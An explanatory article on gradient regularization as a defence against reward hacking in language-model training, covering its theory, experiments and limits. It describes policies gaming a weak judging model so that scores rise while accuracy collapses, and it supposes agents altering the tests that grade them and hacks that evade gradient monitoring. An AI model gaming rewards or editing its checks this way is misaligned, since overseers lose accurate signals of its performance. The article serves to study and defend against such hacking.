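Ackermann and colleagues address false peaks by changing how the policy trains. Their gradient regularization leaves the proxy reward as it is and maximizes

J(θ) − ω · ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the expected proxy reward and θ are the policy's weights. The gradient here measures how fast the expected reward changes as the weights change, whereas the penalty on a discriminator measures how fast the output changes with the input. The aim is to steer the policy away from places where a slight change in its weights would lose a lot of proxy reward.

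The algorithm computes the policy gradient twice, once at the current weights and once after a small shift along the gradient. The difference between the two, divided by the size of the shift, shows how to change the weights to reduce the penalty. In one setup, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the replies.

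One of the three steps in the argument for the method connects small gradients to flat optima. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, sharp or flat, so this step depends on the gradients near the top. Because training uses random samples, it keeps moving the weights around the top. If J falls by cu²/2 at a distance u from the top, the gradient there has size cu. At u = 0.1, this is 10 for a sharp peak with c = 100 and 0.1 for a flat one with c = 1, so the squared penalty is 10,000 times larger on the sharp peak. Training therefore tends to settle on flatter peaks, but it isn't guaranteed to.

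Another link connects flat optima to pairs of similar actions. Ackermann and colleagues call an optimum flat if shifting the weights by up to a certain amount lowers J by at most Δ. They assume continuous actions and a policy that adds Gaussian noise z to a mean action. The slope of the proxy reward must also have a Lipschitz constant M. If the weight shifts can move the mean action by h, the proxy's slope at the mean action is at most

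G = Δ/h + Mh/2 + M · E‖z‖.

Suppose two actions are at most δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than g. If g/δ is greater than G, the two actions can't both lie within (g/δ − G)/M of the mean action, so the policy can produce such a pair only when its noise moves at least one of them beyond that distance.

With one action dimension, h = 0.1, M = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, G is 0.23. At most 1.4% of the pairs the policy samples then have g/δ = 0.5. If Δ is 0.03, this limit rises to 97%.

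The guarantee is weakest for the narrow peaks that motivate the method, because they make M large. A bell-shaped peak of height 1 and standard deviation 0.01 has an M of 10,000, so G is at least 800 with the same noise. The steepest slope on that peak is only about 61, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of the steep pairs on it, however small Δ is.

The remaining link applies the earlier argument that very sharp peaks in a proxy must be partly wrong, this time to the loss on comparisons. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L and g is above Lδ, the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

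2 · (logistic(g) − logistic(Lδ))² · P,

where P is the share of steep pairs. With L = 1, δ = 0.1, g = 2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.025. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

Steep pairs therefore imply that the proxy is inaccurate, but an inaccurate proxy may have none. For example, it may overestimate the reward by 1 over a wide area and change gradually at the edges. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even lead a policy towards such an area, although they didn't observe this.

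The theorem doesn't fit text because distance between replies is hard to define and because a language model picks discrete tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise to an action. The paper also concedes that in mathematics, one could argue that the true reward is nonzero only for the unique correct answer in the required format, so the Lipschitz assumption would fail.

### Results on summaries, chat and mathematics

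The experiments provide better support than the theorem. In one, a language model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, with a stronger reward model used in place of the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness by shifting the policy's weights in 32 random directions and recording the largest drop in proxy reward. The sharpness and the proxy's error on the policy's own summaries both fell as the gradient shrank.

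This run used an indirect form of regularization. It kept the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, but periodically replaced that model with the current policy. With these resets, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. The share also rose for two other models, but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for a fourth.

The table compares explicit gradient regularization with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The chat results are the share of replies that a judging model rated above a reference reply. The other results are the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

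| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | Usual penalty | Gradient regularization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, checked answer | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, checked answer | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
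| Mathematics, judging model | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, judging model | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The largest differences occurred with the judging model, which had access to the correct answer but was easy to mislead. Without a penalty, the policy learned superficial features that raised the judge's scores while its real accuracy collapsed, falling from 37.5% before training to 1.9% for the larger model. The gradient grew when this began, as the theory predicts.

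In the chat experiments, the same model judged the final replies and supplied the preferences for training the reward model, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. With the most accurate of three reward models, the resets did slightly better than gradient regularization.

The results with checked answers suggest that the method also helps for other reasons. An exact-match check does not give wrong answers a high reward, but accuracy still rose by about 3 to 4 points. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to a better balance between the reward for correctness and the easier reward for formatting. On a harder set of problems with the same kind of check, unregularized training raised accuracy on the hardest fifth to 15.2% after 250 steps, but accuracy fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With regularization, it reached 16.2%. More stable training would explain these gains even if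 they were unrelated to errors in the proxy.

None of these experiments counts pairs of similar replies with very different scores, so that intermediate step of the argument remains untested. The policies also had at most 3 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to more capable models if those hack their rewards differently.

### Can reward hacking be flat?

People online have debated whether reward hacking must be sharp. One side argues that a more capable agent can turn a sharp strategy into a flat one. Their example is a pilot landing on an aircraft carrier, where a good landing earns 100, a crash earns -1,000, and ejecting safely over the sea earns 0. A pilot who takes ten seconds to react will crash after any late mistake, but one who reacts in a tenth of a second can correct it.

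Suppose both pilots land successfully 99% of the time, for an expected reward of 89. If a slight change in technique lowers the slow pilot's success rate to 80%, the expected reward falls to −120, so the slow pilot's technique is at a sharp optimum. If the same change lowers the fast pilot's success rate only to 98%, the expected reward falls to 78, so the fast pilot's optimum is fairly flat.

The other side is right that an agent's intelligence can't change where the proxy reward and the true reward differ as functions of outcomes, since the penalty for a crash is 1,000 for both pilots. But gradient regularization depends on how the expected reward varies with the policy's weights, which changes with the agent's ability to recover from mistakes. If an agent can carry out a hack reliably, the hack may be a flat optimum.

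A wider search has a similar effect. Even if 99% of hacks are sharp, an agent that finds 1,000 of them will find about 10 flat ones, and a penalty on sharpness favors those 10. Altering the tests that grade a program may be a flat hack, because many different alterations make every test pass. Sharpness is therefore a useful warning sign for some kinds of reward hacking, such as misleading a weak judge, but not a defining feature.

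### A false peak and a lethal dose

Smoothing the reward can also do harm when the true reward has a threshold. Suppose a reward model scores medical advice by the dose it recommends. Doses become lethal at 10 units, and the score correctly falls from 1 to 0 between 9.95 and 10.05. The model also has an error near a dose of 3, where the score rises by 1 within 0.1 units and falls back just as fast. The slope has magnitude 10 in both places, so a gradient penalty with L = 1 adds the same 81ω at a point on either slope.

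A penalty strong enough to keep the slope at or below 1 nearly removes the error, since a peak that narrow can then be at most 0.1 high. But the drop in reward at the lethal dose then has to stretch over a full unit, from 9.5 to 10.5. A dose of 9.8 scores 0.7 instead of 1, and a lethal dose of 10.2 scores 0.3 instead of 0.

The ranking can now reverse. Suppose the reply with the lethal dose gets an extra 0.5 for its confident style. The safe reply scores higher before smoothing, 1 to 0.5, but the lethal one scores higher afterward, 0.8 to 0.7.

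With a weaker penalty, the data can keep the threshold from being flattened. If many comparisons pair a safe dose with a slightly higher, lethal one, flattening the threshold increases the loss on all of them, and no correct comparison supports the false peak. However, ordinary data rarely contain such close pairs, so a designer can't count on the data to preserve the threshold.

Distinguishing the two cases requires more information than the slope. The most direct test is to find a steep place in the learned reward, write one reply on each side of it, and ask qualified judges to compare them. If the true difference is 1, about 19 judgments are enough to suggest that it is real. If the peak is false, the judges should split about evenly.

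Rewording the advice is an easier way to test whether a sharp change in reward is real. A dose of 10.2 is still dangerous when the advice is rephrased, but a peak that depends on a particular phrase should disappear. Comparing reward models trained on separate data can also help, because a real threshold is more likely than a random error to appear in all of them. The models may still share a bias, such as scoring long replies too highly, and then a change that appears in all of them is weak evidence of a real threshold. If the threshold is already known, the designer can exempt it from the smoothness penalty or use a metric that puts safe and lethal doses far apart.

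Gradient regularization of the policy avoids part of this problem because it leaves the threshold in the reward. If the best-scoring dose lies just below 10, a policy that favors flat optima will tend to recommend a somewhat lower dose. This safety margin is useful in medicine, but a shop whose best price lies just below a drop in demand would lose revenue by charging less.

A reward for an exact answer need not have this problem. Changing 42 to 41 loses the whole reward, but a model that gives 42 with high probability will usually still do so after a small change to its weights. The optimum can therefore be flat in the weights even though a small change to the text can remove the reward. This is consistent with the good results on mathematics with checked answers, but it also shows that flatness in the weights is only loosely related to smoothness in the reward.

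A designer could instead monitor the size of the policy gradient and collect new comparisons whenever it rises. In the experiment with the judging model, this would have revealed the problem as it began. The gradient could also rise when a policy approaches a real threshold, and the new comparisons would then confirm that the reward is right. This method might miss a hack where the learned reward is flat.
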